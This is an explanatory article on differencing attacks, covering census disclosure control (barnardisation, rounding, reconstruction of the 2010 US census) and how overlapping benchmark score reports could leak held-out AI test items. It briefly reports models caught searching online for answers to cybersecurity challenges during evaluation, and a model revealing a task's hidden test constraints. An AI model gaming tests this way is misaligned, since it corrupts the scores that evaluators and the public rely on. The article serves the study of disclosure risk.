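# Can overlapping evaluation reports reveal held-out test items? Differencing attacks on census tables and AI benchmark tables

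## What is a differencing attack, and what could it reveal about a test?

A differencing attack recovers a hidden figure by subtracting one published figure from another. It needs overlapping tables, which are computed from sets of records that partly coincide. The subtraction cancels out what the shared records contribute, so the remainder comes from the records that only one of the tables covers. Statistical offices have worried about this for decades, because they promise confidentiality to the people they count and then publish many tables about them. The same arithmetic applies to tests of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, where an evaluator may publish several summaries of overlapping sets of questions and want to keep some of those questions secret.

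sdctools' *Frequency tables*, a guide to protecting tables of counts, has a small example. One table shows that six men in an area work fewer than 20 hours a week. A second table of the same men uses a wider band, fewer than 25 hours, and shows seven. Subtraction leaves one man who works between 20 and 24 hours, in a band that neither table listed. The guide counts it as a disclosure whenever a comparison of tables lets someone calculate a cell of 0, 1 or 2, since a person alone in a cell is easy to pick out.

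Averages can also reveal individual values. In an example from ACM Queue, an office reports that two people live on a block and that their average age is 35. Their ages must add up to 70, so a resident who is 30 can work out that the other is 40. Hiding small counts doesn't help much either. In an example from hasghar's *Averaging Attacks on TableBuilder*, an office replaces every count of three or fewer with a zero, which hides the three men aged 70 to 79 in a suburb. But the office still shows 31 men aged 60 to 69, and a second table shows 34 men aged 60 to 79, so subtracting 31 from 34 recovers the hidden count. Offices therefore also alter the counts themselves, for instance by barnardisation, which CBS's *Statistical Disclosure Control* defines as randomly adding or subtracting 1 in some cells of a table.

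*Statistical disclosure control for HESA*, a review of the theory of statistical disclosure control (SDC) written for a British education statistics agency, calls differencing "the biggest problem in SDC, and it has no solution". A new table could reveal information when combined with any past or future table. An office with 100 old tables can compare a new one with each of them in 100 steps, but there are also 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples of old tables to check. An "attack" need not be deliberate. The same review notes that accidental disclosures, where a user happens to notice something, are more common than deliberate ones.

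### Why evaluators hold items out

An AI evaluation consists of items, which are single questions, tasks or prompts that an evaluator gives to a model and then grades. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items with a rule for scoring them. Language models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Published items can end up in that text along with their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model may then repeat an answer from memory, so its score no longer measures what it can do.

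Memorised test items can severely distort a model's score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are models that have gone through only the first and largest stage of training. After each model answered a test question, the researchers let it keep writing and checked whether it reproduced other questions from the same test. One of the four, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, along with the reference solutions. Its average over 20 benchmarks was 85.17, the best of the four. When the researchers withdrew credit for every item it had reproduced, its average fell to 68.55, the worst of the four. That correction is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. *CoEval* (2026) avoided this ambiguity in a controlled test by training a very small model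 to memorise 200 public science questions. The small model then scored 100% on those questions, against 84.5% for a stronger model, GPT-4o mini. On 100 fresh questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini scored 81%.

Evaluators respond by keeping some items, called held-out items, from the public and from model developers, so that nobody can train or tune a model on them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which a benchmark has a public part for quick experiments and a private part with restricted access. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that keeping questions, answers or both private can reduce the risk of contamination.

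### Why reports give totals

A benchmark result usually reaches the public as one number. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions. People want the number because they expect it to hold for similar questions, and hardly anyone cares about those particular 500, so a total seems to be enough.

Evaluators tend to publish totals, partly from habit and partly from caution. Every benchmark run produces a result for each item, but evaluators routinely discard these results once they have the total, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). When the subject is dangerous, they withhold detail deliberately. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing whether models give hazardous chemical, biological or cyber help, publishes only aggregate statistics and lets only vetted users see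 the models' raw answers. A safety evaluation summary, a published account of a model's results on tests of dangerous or undesirable behaviour, usually gives totals by category. Some give even less detail. *EvalCards* (2025) describes an open model whose developers reported safety as a single average over six datasets, so outsiders could not tell how it did on toxicity or bias.

The argument for item-level release is that nobody can spot a broken or memorised question from an average. One objection is that release would worsen contamination, but according to the same position paper, its proposal is compatible with held-out sets, verified access and delayed publication.

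### The table of item outcomes

Every total is computed from a table with one row for each model and one column for each item. Each cell records an item outcome, which is 1 if the model passed the item in a given run and 0 if it failed. Here is an invented example with three models and five items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 of 5 |
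| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 |

A score is the sum of the cells in all or part of one row. Model A's overall score is the sum of all five of its cells. If items 1 to 3 concern chemistry, its chemistry score is the sum of the first three, or 2 out of 3. Real tables, which Stanford AIMS Lab calls response matrices, are far larger. The lab lists one for the benchmark MMLU-Pro with 48 models and 12,257 items, or 588,336 cells. A leaderboard built on it could contain as few as 48 numbers, one overall score per model.

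Let S(A) be the number of items in a set A that a model passes. If B is a smaller set whose items all belong to A, then S(A) − S(B) is the number of passes on the items that are in A but not in B. When only one item is left over, this difference is 1 if the model passed that item and 0 if it failed.

### Forty tasks, then thirty-nine

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model passed 31 of 40 tasks. Later the evaluator finds that one task was faulty, drops it, and publishes a corrected table in which the model passed 30 of 39. The model must have passed the dropped task, because otherwise its corrected score would be 31 of 39. If the table covers ten models, the correction reveals whether each of them passed that task.

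The inference rests on three assumptions.

Both figures must come from the same run, with the same grading. If the evaluator reran the model on the 39 remaining tasks, the model might have failed the dropped task the first time and then failed another that it had passed before, which also gives 30 of 39. Such changes are common. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs vary between runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. Fixing the grading program can also change results on other tasks.

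The reader must also know how many tasks are in each set. A score of 77.5% means 31 passes out of 40 tasks, but 62 out of 80. A reader who knows the sizes can work out the number of passes from the percentages here, because 30 of 39 is 76.9% and 31 of 39 is 79.5%.

Finally, the sets must be nested, meaning all 39 tasks must be among the original 40. Suppose the evaluator instead replaced the faulty task with a new one, so both tables cover 40 tasks. A rise from 31 to 32 means the model failed the old task and passed the new one, and a fall to 30 means the reverse. If the score stays at 31, the model either passed both or failed both, and the reader cannot tell which.

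Removing several tasks at once can also hide which ones the model passed. If removing three tasks changes the score from 31 of 40 to 29 of 37, the model passed two of the three, but the totals don't show which two. They would reveal all three outcomes only if the model had passed all three or none.

### Four secrets

In the 40-task example, the reader learns a single 1. How much that matters depends on what the evaluator wanted to protect. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark's content into questions, answer keys, the rule for matching answers to keys, and the method for adding up the results. Four secrets matter when considering leaks.

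The text of an item is its wording and any files or images the model receives. A developer who has the text can train a model on it.

The answer key is the set of correct answers the evaluator uses to grade responses. For a programming task, it may be a set of hidden tests. A task's text and its key can leak separately. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers gave Kimi-K3.1-Pro a task that required a four-part harmony. When they asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task set no limits on the voices. Keys need protection during a test as well as before it. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI testing, has caught models searching the internet for walkthroughs and answers to cybersecurity challenges.

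Membership is whether a known item belongs to the held-out set. The outsider already has the item's text, perhaps from an old examination, and wants to know whether it counts towards the score. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, publishes sample items that were never in the live test. Readers can see what the questions look like, but all they learn about membership is that the samples are not in the set.

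The outcome is one cell of the table, which records whether a given model passed a given item. It can be sensitive even when nobody intends to train on the item. For example, in a test of dangerous abilities, passing a particular task may show that a model can help with a particular harmful step.

Having one of these does not necessarily give the others. An outcome without the text is only a digit for an unknown question. A key without the text, such as a list of letters, is useful mainly to someone who can submit answers in the right order.

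### Three parties

What a differencing attack can reveal depends partly on who attempts it. A reader is an outsider who sees only published reports. Readers can subtract one published result from another and combine the differences with other public information, but they cannot influence which tables appear.

Unlike a reader, a submitter can choose which answers or models to send for scoring, and then sees the scores. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out a programme of this type. Companies hand over models, NIST runs them on data that the companies never see, and a public leaderboard shows the scores by dataset and task.

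The third party is the developer whose servers receive the prompts. Many models run only on their developer's machines, so an evaluator has to send each item there in full. Truong and colleagues observe that every such call gives the developer a chance to log the item, which may later end up in training data. *M-GATE* acknowledges sending its private items to some providers under standard terms of service. The developer then has the text without needing a differencing attack, although the evaluator can keep the answer key. One company may be reader, submitter and recipient of prompts at once, but it can learn different things in each role.

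Which of these four secrets, if any, can a reader or a submitter recover by comparing repeated reports on overlapping sets of items? Would the methods that statistical offices use to protect census tables also protect a held-out test?

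## How does barnardisation hide a count, and how is it unpicked?

For the 1971, 1981 and 1991 censuses, British census offices used barnardisation, which randomly adjusts table cells by +1, 0 or −1. They also had a simpler rule against publishing tables for very small areas. Differencing is easier to follow when only the size rule applies, because the tables are exact and subtracting one from another can give exact counts for an area too small to publish.

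### Two sets of boundaries

*Geographically intelligent disclosure control for flexible aggregation of census data*, by Young, Martin and Skinner, gives tables of invented figures for two zones, one wholly inside the other. Each table counts residents by age and by whether they claim a benefit. Subtracting the inner zone's table from the outer zone's gives a third table, for the area between the two boundaries.

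| | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–30 | Aged 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger zone, claiming | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| Larger zone, not claiming | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Smaller zone, claiming | 9 | 16 | 19 |
| Smaller zone, not claiming | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Strip, claiming | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Strip, not claiming | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No published count is below 8, yet the strip holds one claimant aged 16 to 20 and one person aged 21 to 30 who does not claim. A neighbour who knows the younger person now knows that they claim the benefit. The method also works on groups of zones, as long as one group lies wholly inside the other.

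In a 1998 paper, Oliver Duke-Williams and Phil Rees of the University of Leeds asked whether a census office could safely publish figures for more than one set of small areas. The project behind the paper assessed the risk with a program, DIFFGEOG, which examined the zones created when one set of boundaries crosses another and the number of people and households in each zone. According to the project's summary, the risk depended on the second set of boundaries. The census offices had already published tables for both postal sectors and enumeration districts, the small areas that each had one census-taker, and that combination left no zone below the minimum size. Regular grid squares did create a risk. The project's remedy was a quadtree, a grid with squares of different sizes, adjusted until every square held more than the minimum.

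The official rule became stricter than that. National Records of Scotland's *Disclosure Control* lists creating only one set of output areas, the smallest areas with published results, as one of its safeguards, because someone could difference two overlapping sets. Young and colleagues describe the wider British practice as publishing counts only for groups of those smallest areas. If every published area is a group of whole output areas, subtracting one from another leaves whole output areas, each of which already meets the minimum. The rule disadvantages users whose boundaries don't match the output areas, such as health planners after a reorganisation.

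Openshaw, Duke-Williams and Rees (1997) thought differencing was less serious. In *Measuring Confidentiality Risks in Census Data*, they called it "a breach of an arbitrary minimum size rule" whose effectiveness nobody had measured. They knew of no disclosure from the census by then. They also pointed out that the census offices had already altered the figures in the 1991 tables at random before anyone could subtract one table from another. The protection this gave depends on how barnardisation works.

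### Adding or subtracting one

Census offices began producing statistics for enumeration districts with the 1961 and 1966 censuses. They added no protection until 1971, when they introduced both minimum sizes and random adjustment. The University of Leeds' *Census Data Confidentiality* attributes the change to "mischievous political concerns". The random adjustment, known as barnardisation, appears to be named after George Barnard, a mathematician at the University of Essex and president of the Royal Statistical Society, who helped review the security of the 1971 census. The government credited him with the idea.

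Let p be the probability that the office alters a given cell. The office adds 1 with probability p/2, subtracts 1 with probability p/2, and leaves the cell unchanged with probability 1 − p. With p = 0.2, a true count of 4 appears as 4 in 80% of cases, as 3 in 10% and as 5 in 10%. The average change is zero. The office usually leaves zeros unchanged, and it calculates row and column totals after the adjustment so that each table adds up.

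The offices never published p's value. In *Benchmarking the Effect of Cell Adjustment on Tabular Outputs*, Williamson used 0.2 to imitate the 1981 and 1991 censuses, but called the true figure a matter of conjecture and saw some evidence that it was lower. The calculations below use 0.2.

Because the office never changes a 0, a published count of 1 or more always means that at least one such person exists. A published 1 comes from either a true 1, which the office leaves alone with probability 0.8, or a true 2, which it lowers with probability 0.1. If true ones and twos are equally common, a published 1 is correct eight times out of nine.

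Each figure for the strip of land in the example above is the difference between two published cells, and each cell has its own adjustment. If the office adjusts the two tables independently, the adjustments cancel out or are both zero 66% of the time, and subtraction then gives the correct figure. Openshaw and colleagues were right that the adjustment protected the strip, but the subtracted figure is still a reader's best guess.

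The details changed between censuses. In 1971 the offices paired areas and gave matching cells opposite adjustments, so a cell that went up by 1 in one area went down by 1 in the other, unless that would have made it negative. This kept errors from building up when users added areas together, but the offices dropped the pairing for 1991. Martin (1993), in *The UK Census of Population 1991*, describes two levels of adjustment in that census. Tables for enumeration districts received the usual −1 to +1. The more detailed Local Base Statistics received −2 to +2, because finer categories carried a higher risk. The offices produced the wider range by applying the ordinary adjustment twice, which at p = 0.2 leaves about 66% of non-zero cells with their true value.

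According to Openshaw and colleagues, the 1991 census had about 10,000 published counts for each enumeration district of perhaps 400 people. The same answers on a census form went into many tables, so a reader had many related counts to compare.

### The same count in several tables

Suppose the same group of people appears in several tables and the office draws a fresh adjustment each time. A reader who sees 5, 6 and 7 for that group's count can tell, without knowing p, that the true count is 6, because only 6 is within one of all three.

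This certainty requires at least one table with +1 and at least one with −1. With m tables, the chance that no table has +1 is (1 − p/2)^m. The chance that no table has −1 is the same. Adding the two counts one case twice, namely the case where the office left every copy alone, which has probability (1 − p)^m. The chance that at least one of the two adjustments is missing is therefore 2(1 − p/2)^m − (1 − p)^m, and the chance that both occur is

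1 − 2(1 − p/2)^m + (1 − p)^m.

A reader can make a good guess long before being certain. If the highest and lowest published values differ by two, the best guess is the midpoint. Otherwise it is the value that appears most often. The last column below treats every true count as equally likely beforehand and ignores the special treatment of zeros.

| Number of tables | Chance that the true value is certain | Chance that the best guess is right |
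|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 80% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 95% |
| 5 | 14.7% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 41% | 99.9% |

The reader can also tell how far to trust each guess. When all three tables show the same value, which happens about half the time, that value has a 99.6% chance of being correct. When two tables agree and the third differs by one, the majority value has an 89% chance of being correct.

With a smaller p, an attacker can be certain of the true value less often, but nobody is better protected, because each published figure is more likely to be correct. With p = 0.04, ten tables determine the true value only 3% of the time, but a single published figure is correct 96% of the time.

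Unpicking the counts this way depends on the adjustments being independent. If an office uses the same adjustment whenever the same cell appears, ten copies reveal no more than one. The later cell key method is based on this idea. Martin notes that in the 1991 tables, figures for one area could differ from table to table, and even between two cells of one table. Any count published repeatedly with fresh noise has this weakness, as would a model's score on a category of test items.

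### Totals that two tables share

Two tables can cover the same people without sharing any cells. One may split them by sex and the other by neighbourhood, but both have the same true total. The office adjusts each table's cells before adding them up, so the published totals can differ, and the difference gives information about the adjustments.

Suppose 12 people in a district have a certain illness. The table by sex shows 7 men and 5 women, which makes 12, but the table by neighbourhood shows 3, 5 and 3, which makes 11, so at least one of these five cells must be wrong. The table by sex alone gives a 66% chance that the true total is 12, and the table by neighbourhood alone gives a 56% chance that it is 11. A reader who combines them, again treating all true values as equally likely beforehand, gets 57% for 12 and 40% for 11.

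The table by sex gives a more reliable total because it has fewer cells, and so fewer adjustments to add up. If a table has k non-zero cells, the typical error in its total, measured by the standard deviation, is the square root of kp. For two cells that is about 0.6 of a person. One table in Williamson's study, by age, sex and marital status, had 84 interior cells, and if none of them were zero the figure would be about 4 people. The smallest available table therefore gives the best total for checking the larger ones.

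Shared totals sometimes reveal every cell. If two tables each split the same group into two cells, and the cells add up to 10 in one table and 14 in the other, the true total must be 12. The office must have lowered both cells by one in the first table and raised both by one in the second. A gap this wide would occur about once in 5,000 pairs of such tables.

### An exact total for a larger area

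An unadjusted total gives the exact sum of the true counts. Suppose the office also publishes an exact total of 12 for the whole district, while the neighbourhood cells still read 3, 5 and 3. Each true value could be one lower, the same or one higher, which makes 27 combinations, but only six of them add up to 12.

| True counts | What the office must have done | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 3 | Lowered the first | 32.8% |
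| 3, 6, 3 | Lowered the second | 32.8% |
| 3, 5, 4 | Lowered the third | 32.8% |
| 4, 6, 2 | Lowered the first and second, raised the third | 0.5% |
| 4, 4, 4 | Lowered the first and third, raised the second | 0.5% |
| 2, 6, 4 | Lowered the second and third, raised the first | 0.5% |

The reader now knows that at least one neighbourhood has a missing case, and can be 98% sure that the office altered just one cell, but doesn't know which. Confidence in each published figure has fallen from 80% to 66%, because the exact total proves that at least one of them is wrong. An exact total of 11 would have raised that confidence to 94%, and with an exact total of 14 the only possible counts would be 4, 6 and 4.

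Combining this with a second copy of one cell reveals more. If another table, adjusted separately, shows 4 for the first neighbourhood, the probability that the true counts are 4, 5 and 3 rises from 33% to 78%.

Exact totals were not hard to find. Martin records that the 1991 census did not modify the basic counts in three of its tables or the counts of establishments in a fourth. In 1971, paired areas received opposite adjustments, which cancel out, so anyone who knew which two areas formed a pair could add their cells and get the true sum, except where the office had avoided a negative count.

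### Leukaemia in Dumfries and Galloway

The best-known test of barnardisation was a court case. In January 2005 Michael Collie, acting for a member of the Scottish Parliament, asked Scotland's Common Services Agency for the number of childhood leukaemia cases in Dumfries and Galloway, by year and census ward. People in the area had long worried about a military firing range and nearby nuclear sites. The agency refused because the numbers were so small that they might identify the children.

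The Scottish Information Commissioner, who rules on such refusals, agreed that the agency could withhold the exact figures. But the agency had shown him draft guidance on barnardisation, and in August 2005 he ordered the agency to release a barnardised version of the table, unless Collie preferred yearly totals for the whole area. The agency appealed, and Scotland's Court of Session sided with the Commissioner, reasoning that an adjusted table is about wards and years and no longer about individual children.

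In *Common Services Agency (Appellants) v Scottish Information Commissioner (Respondent) (Scotland)* (2008), the House of Lords found that reasoning irrelevant. The test under data protection law was whether anyone could still identify a child. Lord Hope compared barnardisation to blacking out parts of a document, and accepted that the agency could release the table if the method made it truly anonymous. Whether it did was a question of fact that the Commissioner had never answered, so the Lords sent the case back to him.

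In *Decision 021/2005 Mr Michael Collie and the Common Services Agency* (2010), the Scottish Information Commissioner found that the barnardised figures could lead to identification by themselves, and that the method did not disguise the data as he had once believed, "at least as deployed by the CSA". He gave no calculation to support these findings. He ordered the agency to release exact yearly totals for the whole health board area instead.

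The agency's rule, as Lord Hope described it, supplies part of the missing argument. It kept zeros at zero, added 0 or +1 to a count of 1, and added −1, 0 or +1 to counts from 2 to 4, so no positive count could become zero. The published table would therefore have shown zeros exactly where there were no cases, revealing every ward and year in which a child had fallen ill. Because the disease was so rare, this was most of the information there was to hide. Identifying the child would also have taken local knowledge, but in a small ward somebody usually has it.

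The census version would have been only slightly better. It lowers some ones to zero, so a zero may hide a case, but a positive count still proves there is one. To make positive counts uncertain as well, the agency would have to turn some zeros into ones. In a table where almost every count is zero, the invented cases could soon outnumber the real ones, and people looking for a cluster near a nuclear site would have found false clusters created by the agency.

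The Commissioner assumed that the agency summed its rows and columns after the adjustment, because otherwise the risk that readers could work back to the true cells would be too high. His 2005 order had offered the adjusted table and the exact yearly totals as alternatives. Releasing both would have given readers the exact sum that the neighbourhood example relies on.

### What replaced it

The census offices had given up barnardisation before Collie made his request. According to a review of methods for the 2011 census, it was easy to understand and apply, kept each table consistent with its own totals, and did not raise or lower counts on average. But it left most cells unaltered, gave different values for the same count in separate tables, and could be unpicked wherever tables overlapped or an exact total was available. The unaltered cells were the most serious weakness, because a published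 1 was so likely to represent a real person.

For the 2001 census, the British offices swapped a small proportion of records between areas before making any tables. England and Wales also altered small counts afterwards, according to slides from National Records of Scotland (2013). For 2011, all three British offices chose targeted record swapping, which Scotland's Census (2010) describes as a refined version of Scotland's 2001 method.

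With swapping, the office changes the records once, so every table drawn from them shows the same altered count, the shared totals agree, and a reader has no fresh noise to average away. Young and colleagues argue that this is also more practical, because an office that adjusts finished tables must, in theory, check each new one against everything it has already published, while an office that adjusts the records can do the work once. Subtraction still produces a figure for a small strip of land, but the reader can't be sure that the person counted there really lives there, although most do because only a small share of records are moved.

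Random adjustment returned in another form for the 2021 census, when the Office for National Statistics (ONS) altered cell counts by small amounts. ONS was more likely to change small counts than large ones.

### The case for the old method

Barnardisation distorted users' analyses less than several methods that other offices preferred. Williamson tested this on 1,141 counts from 11 tables of the 1991 census, covering 5,350 enumeration districts. He treated the published figures as true, although the census offices had already barnardised them, and applied five methods to them. To imitate ordinary use, he grouped neighbouring districts into 1,000 clusters of 16 and ranked the clusters on 17 percentages, such as the share of residents out of work. He then checked how often a cluster stayed in its correct twentieth of the ranking.

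| Method | Correct twentieth, overall | Correct when the cluster belonged in the lowest twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| Barnardisation, p = 0.2 | 90% | 98% |
| Random rounding to multiples of 3 (New Zealand) | 77% | 94% |
| Rounding only counts of 1 and 2 (Australia; England and Wales in 2001) | 73% | 94% |
| Random rounding to multiples of 5 (Canada) | 70% | 93% |

The fifth method, which no office had officially adopted, reached 87% overall. It also rounded only ones and twos, but treated the totals separately from the cells.

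Barnardisation did well on percentages because its small changes tend to cancel out and it seldom turns a 1 or 2 into a zero. It did less well on table totals because it alters a larger share of the cells that go into them. Its advantage also shrinks at the ends of the ranking, where every method was at least 93% accurate for the 5% of areas with the greatest need, to which many British policies direct money.

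Williamson measured the damage to analyses and left the risk of disclosure to others, so his results can't show that barnardisation was the better choice overall. About 60% of the cells inside his tables were zeros, which the method never changes, and at p = 0.2 it changes a fifth of the rest. The other 92% of cells stay exactly as they were, which keeps the tables accurate for analysts but also helps anyone trying to find a neighbour in them.

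## What have attacks on rounded and published census tables recovered?

With random rounding, a statistical office moves each count up or down to a multiple of a base, using probabilities set so that the rounded count equals the true count on average. If the base is 5, a true count of 16 becomes 15 four times out of five and 20 once in five, while a count of 18 becomes 20 three times out of five. Multiples of 5 never change. A published 20 can therefore mean anything from 16 to 24, a much wider range than barnardisation leaves. If all true counts are equally likely beforehand, the best guess is 20, which is right only one time in five.

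Some offices instead use conventional rounding, which always goes to the nearest multiple. Rounding has recently become more important in the United States because a Department of Commerce order of June 2026 forbids the Census Bureau to add random noise to any statistic. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, requires the Bureau to prefer "coarsening" and allows it to suppress figures only as a last resort. According to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products" (DAO 216-26)* (2026), coarsening covers rounding, merging categories and reporting in ranges.

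### Rounded counts as inequalities

Each rounded count sets a lower and an upper limit on the true count. If the published count is 20, for example, the true count is from 16 to 24. Totals add equations, because the true numbers of men and women must sum to the true number of people. Since all the counts are whole numbers, a program called an integer solver can search for values that satisfy all these conditions and find the smallest and largest possible value of each count. When those two values are equal, the reader knows the count exactly.

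*A Measure of Disclosure Risk for Tables of Counts* (Smith and Elliot, 2008) gives an example of a three-by-three table of counts. An office rounds each cell to the nearest multiple of 3, so a published 0 means a true count of 0 or 1, and a published 3 means 2, 3 or 4. Four of the true counts are zero, but the rounded cells alone don't show which.

The office then publishes the rounded totals too. For one variable, the three category totals appear as 6, 9 and 0, and the grand total as 12. The true category totals must be at least 5, 8 and 0, which add up to 13. But the true grand total can't be more than 13, because it was published as 12, so the category totals must be exactly 5, 8 and 0. The category with a total of 0 has three cells, which must all be zero. The reader has recovered three of the four hidden zeros, even though the office rounded every figure.

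The exact totals also narrow the possible values of the remaining cells. In the category with 8 people, the three cells can hold at most 4, 4 and 1, so each of the two larger cells must hold at least 3. Rounding alone would have allowed 2.

A zero can reveal something about everyone in a table, because it rules out a combination of characteristics. An intruder can also create new zeros by subtracting people they know. Smith and Elliot measure this risk by the subtraction-attribution probability, which is the chance that an intruder who knows a random group of n people can subtract them and prove that at least one cell is then empty. For an exact table with counts of 2, 1 and 3, the chance is 1 in 6 for an intruder who knows one person, since only subtracting the person who is alone in a cell creates a zero. The chance rises to 40% for two people, 70% for three and 100% for four.

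Smith and Elliot also simulated 1,200 tables, each with 12 cells and about 24 people, and rounded the cells and the total to the nearest 5. In 812 of the tables, an intruder who knew 12 people had at least an even chance of finding a zero. However, most combinations are empty in a table that crosses thirty variables, and Smith and Elliot doubt that anyone would care to learn that a particular one is empty.

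### The 2021 Canadian census

In *Random (Un)rounding* (2023), West, Vecna and Chowdhury applied the same reasoning to a real census. Statistics Canada had randomly rounded the counts in its 2021 tables to multiples of 5. It rounded each count separately, even when one was the sum of others, and it published the exact population of every area.

Suppose an area has exactly 48 residents, and the published counts for ages 0 to 14, 15 to 64, and 65 and over are all 20. Statistics Canada never rounds a count of 15 or fewer to 20, so each group has at least 16 people. Three groups of 16 add up to 48, so each group must have exactly 16. Similarly, an exact total of 72 would mean that each group had 24.

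Rounding moves a count by at most 4, so the sum of n rounded counts can differ from the exact total by at most 4n. When the gap is exactly 4n, every count must have moved by 4 in the same direction, whether or not the published counts are equal. Newmarket, Ontario, had an exact population of 87,942, with published counts of 42,560 men and 45,390 women. Those add up to 87,950, which is 8 too many, so both counts were rounded up by 4 and the true counts were 42,556 and 45,386.

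Such gaps are rare. Each true count must lie at the edge of its range and then round in the less likely direction, and each of these happens one time in five. For two counts, allowing for both directions, the chance is 2 × (1/5)^4, or about 1 in 313. For three counts it is about 1 in 7,813. But the census covered about 61,000 areas, so a reader could expect to find a few hundred such gaps.

An attack without an exact total needs more luck. West and colleagues give an invented example in which the number of people whose mother tongue is a Celtic language is published, after rounding, as 60. Its four categories (Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Welsh and other Celtic languages) are each published as 20. A count published as 20 must be at least 16, so the four true counts add up to at least 64. A total published as 60 can't be more than 64, so each category must have exactly 16 speakers. The attack works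 with four categories because four counts at the edge of their ranges give a total that is also at the edge of its range. With two or three categories, the true total falls short of the edge, which leaves more than one solution.

A slightly smaller gap still allows a good guess. If the sum of three age groups differs from the exact population by 11 instead of 12, rounding changed two groups by 4 and the third by 3. The reader doesn't know which group changed by 3, but guessing 4 for any given group is right two times out of three. When three categories and their total are all rounded, a similar pattern leaves four equally likely solutions, and the most likely value for each count is right three times out of four.

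| What the reader compares | Successes predicted | Successes found | Values obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women with an exact total | 195 | 285 | 570, exact |
| Three age groups with an exact total | 8 | 18 | 54, exact |
| Four categories with a rounded total | 0.09 | 0 | None |
| Three age groups with an exact total, gap of 11 | 48 | 83 | 249, each with a 2 in 3 chance of being right |
| Three categories with a rounded total | 188 | 216 | 864, each with a 3 in 4 chance of being right |

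West and colleagues recovered 624 exact values and 1,113 probable ones in total. The probable values are a real improvement on guessing a count from its rounded value alone, which has a one-in-five chance of being right. All the exact values came from areas where the reader could use the exact population.

The attack on men and women succeeded 285 times, against a predicted 195. Chance alone would rarely shift that figure by more than about 30, so at least one assumption behind the prediction must be wrong. West and colleagues left the discrepancy for later work. If Statistics Canada's rounding probabilities differed from the ones they assumed, the attack could succeed more often and still recover the correct value each time. But if rounding sometimes moved a count by more than 4, some of the "exact" values would be wrong. They had only public tables, so they could not check the recovered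 values against the true counts.

They also tried a solver that lists every solution. It finds one set of possible true counts that fits the published table, adds a rule forbidding that set, and repeats until no solutions are left. They then weighted each solution by the probability that rounding would have turned its counts into the published ones. For the small community of Colville Lake, this gave a 90% chance that 27, 28 or 29 residents were under 15. The method can be applied to any area, but it is slow, and for most areas it finds too many solutions to reveal much.

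The recovered values are totals, such as the number of women in a town, not any individual's answers. West and colleagues call their findings "a vulnerability in the methodology but not an imminent personal risk". They considered only counts above 10 because Statistics Canada's rule for smaller counts was unclear. Confidentiality rules exist mainly to protect these smaller counts.

### From counts to people

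Reconstruction can also target the individual records behind a set of tables. A solver treats each person's age, sex and other characteristics as unknowns, and each published cell limits how many people can have a given combination of them. A solution is a complete list of hypothetical people whose records would produce the published tables.

In *Reconstruction Attack Risk using Statistics Canada Census Data*, Abado and Stefan (2024), two Statistics Canada employees, tested a reconstruction attack on artificial data. They generated 30 communities of 50 people, drawing each person's age, gender and marital status from the real Canadian distribution. For each community, they made four tables like those Statistics Canada publishes and rounded every count at random to a multiple of 5. A population published as 50 could then be as high as 54, so they gave the solver 54 possible people and had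 it determine which of them existed.

On average, the reconstructed lists contained exact matches for 27% of the real people, compared with about 90% without rounding. Some matches are expected by chance, because any two communities drawn from the same population have some people in common. When Abado and Stefan compared their artificial communities with each other, 15% of people matched. When they accepted ages that differed by up to two years, 62% of people matched through reconstruction and 50% matched by chance.

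They also imagined an intruder who knew everything about a community except one characteristic of one person. With unrounded tables, this intruder could always work out the missing characteristic. With rounded tables, the intruder could work out age about half the time and gender about three quarters of the time. For marital status, the intruder would be right only about a quarter of the time, which is worse than always guessing "married".

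These tests were small and used few tables, and Abado and Stefan warn that more tables could raise the match rate. The US Census Bureau had already run a reconstruction covering a whole country.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, many of them for census blocks, which can have a single resident. It swapped some households between areas, then made exact tables from the swapped records. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct the records from those tables. The figures here come from the final version, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025.

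A reader can reconstruct the record of a block's only resident without a computer, by combining tables that each contain only part of it. For example, one block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was White, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he wasn't Hispanic.

For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues turned 34 tables into equations and used a commercial solver to look for each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (in the US census, Hispanic or not). Two of the tables together gave the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age bands in every block, so the solver had to work out only each person's race, ethnicity and exact age within the band.

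Of the 308.7 million reconstructed records, 46.6% matched the original census answers on all five characteristics. The figure rises to 91.9% if the age only has to fall in the right band, because most tables for blocks give adult ages in bands of several years and the solver often has little information for choosing an exact age.

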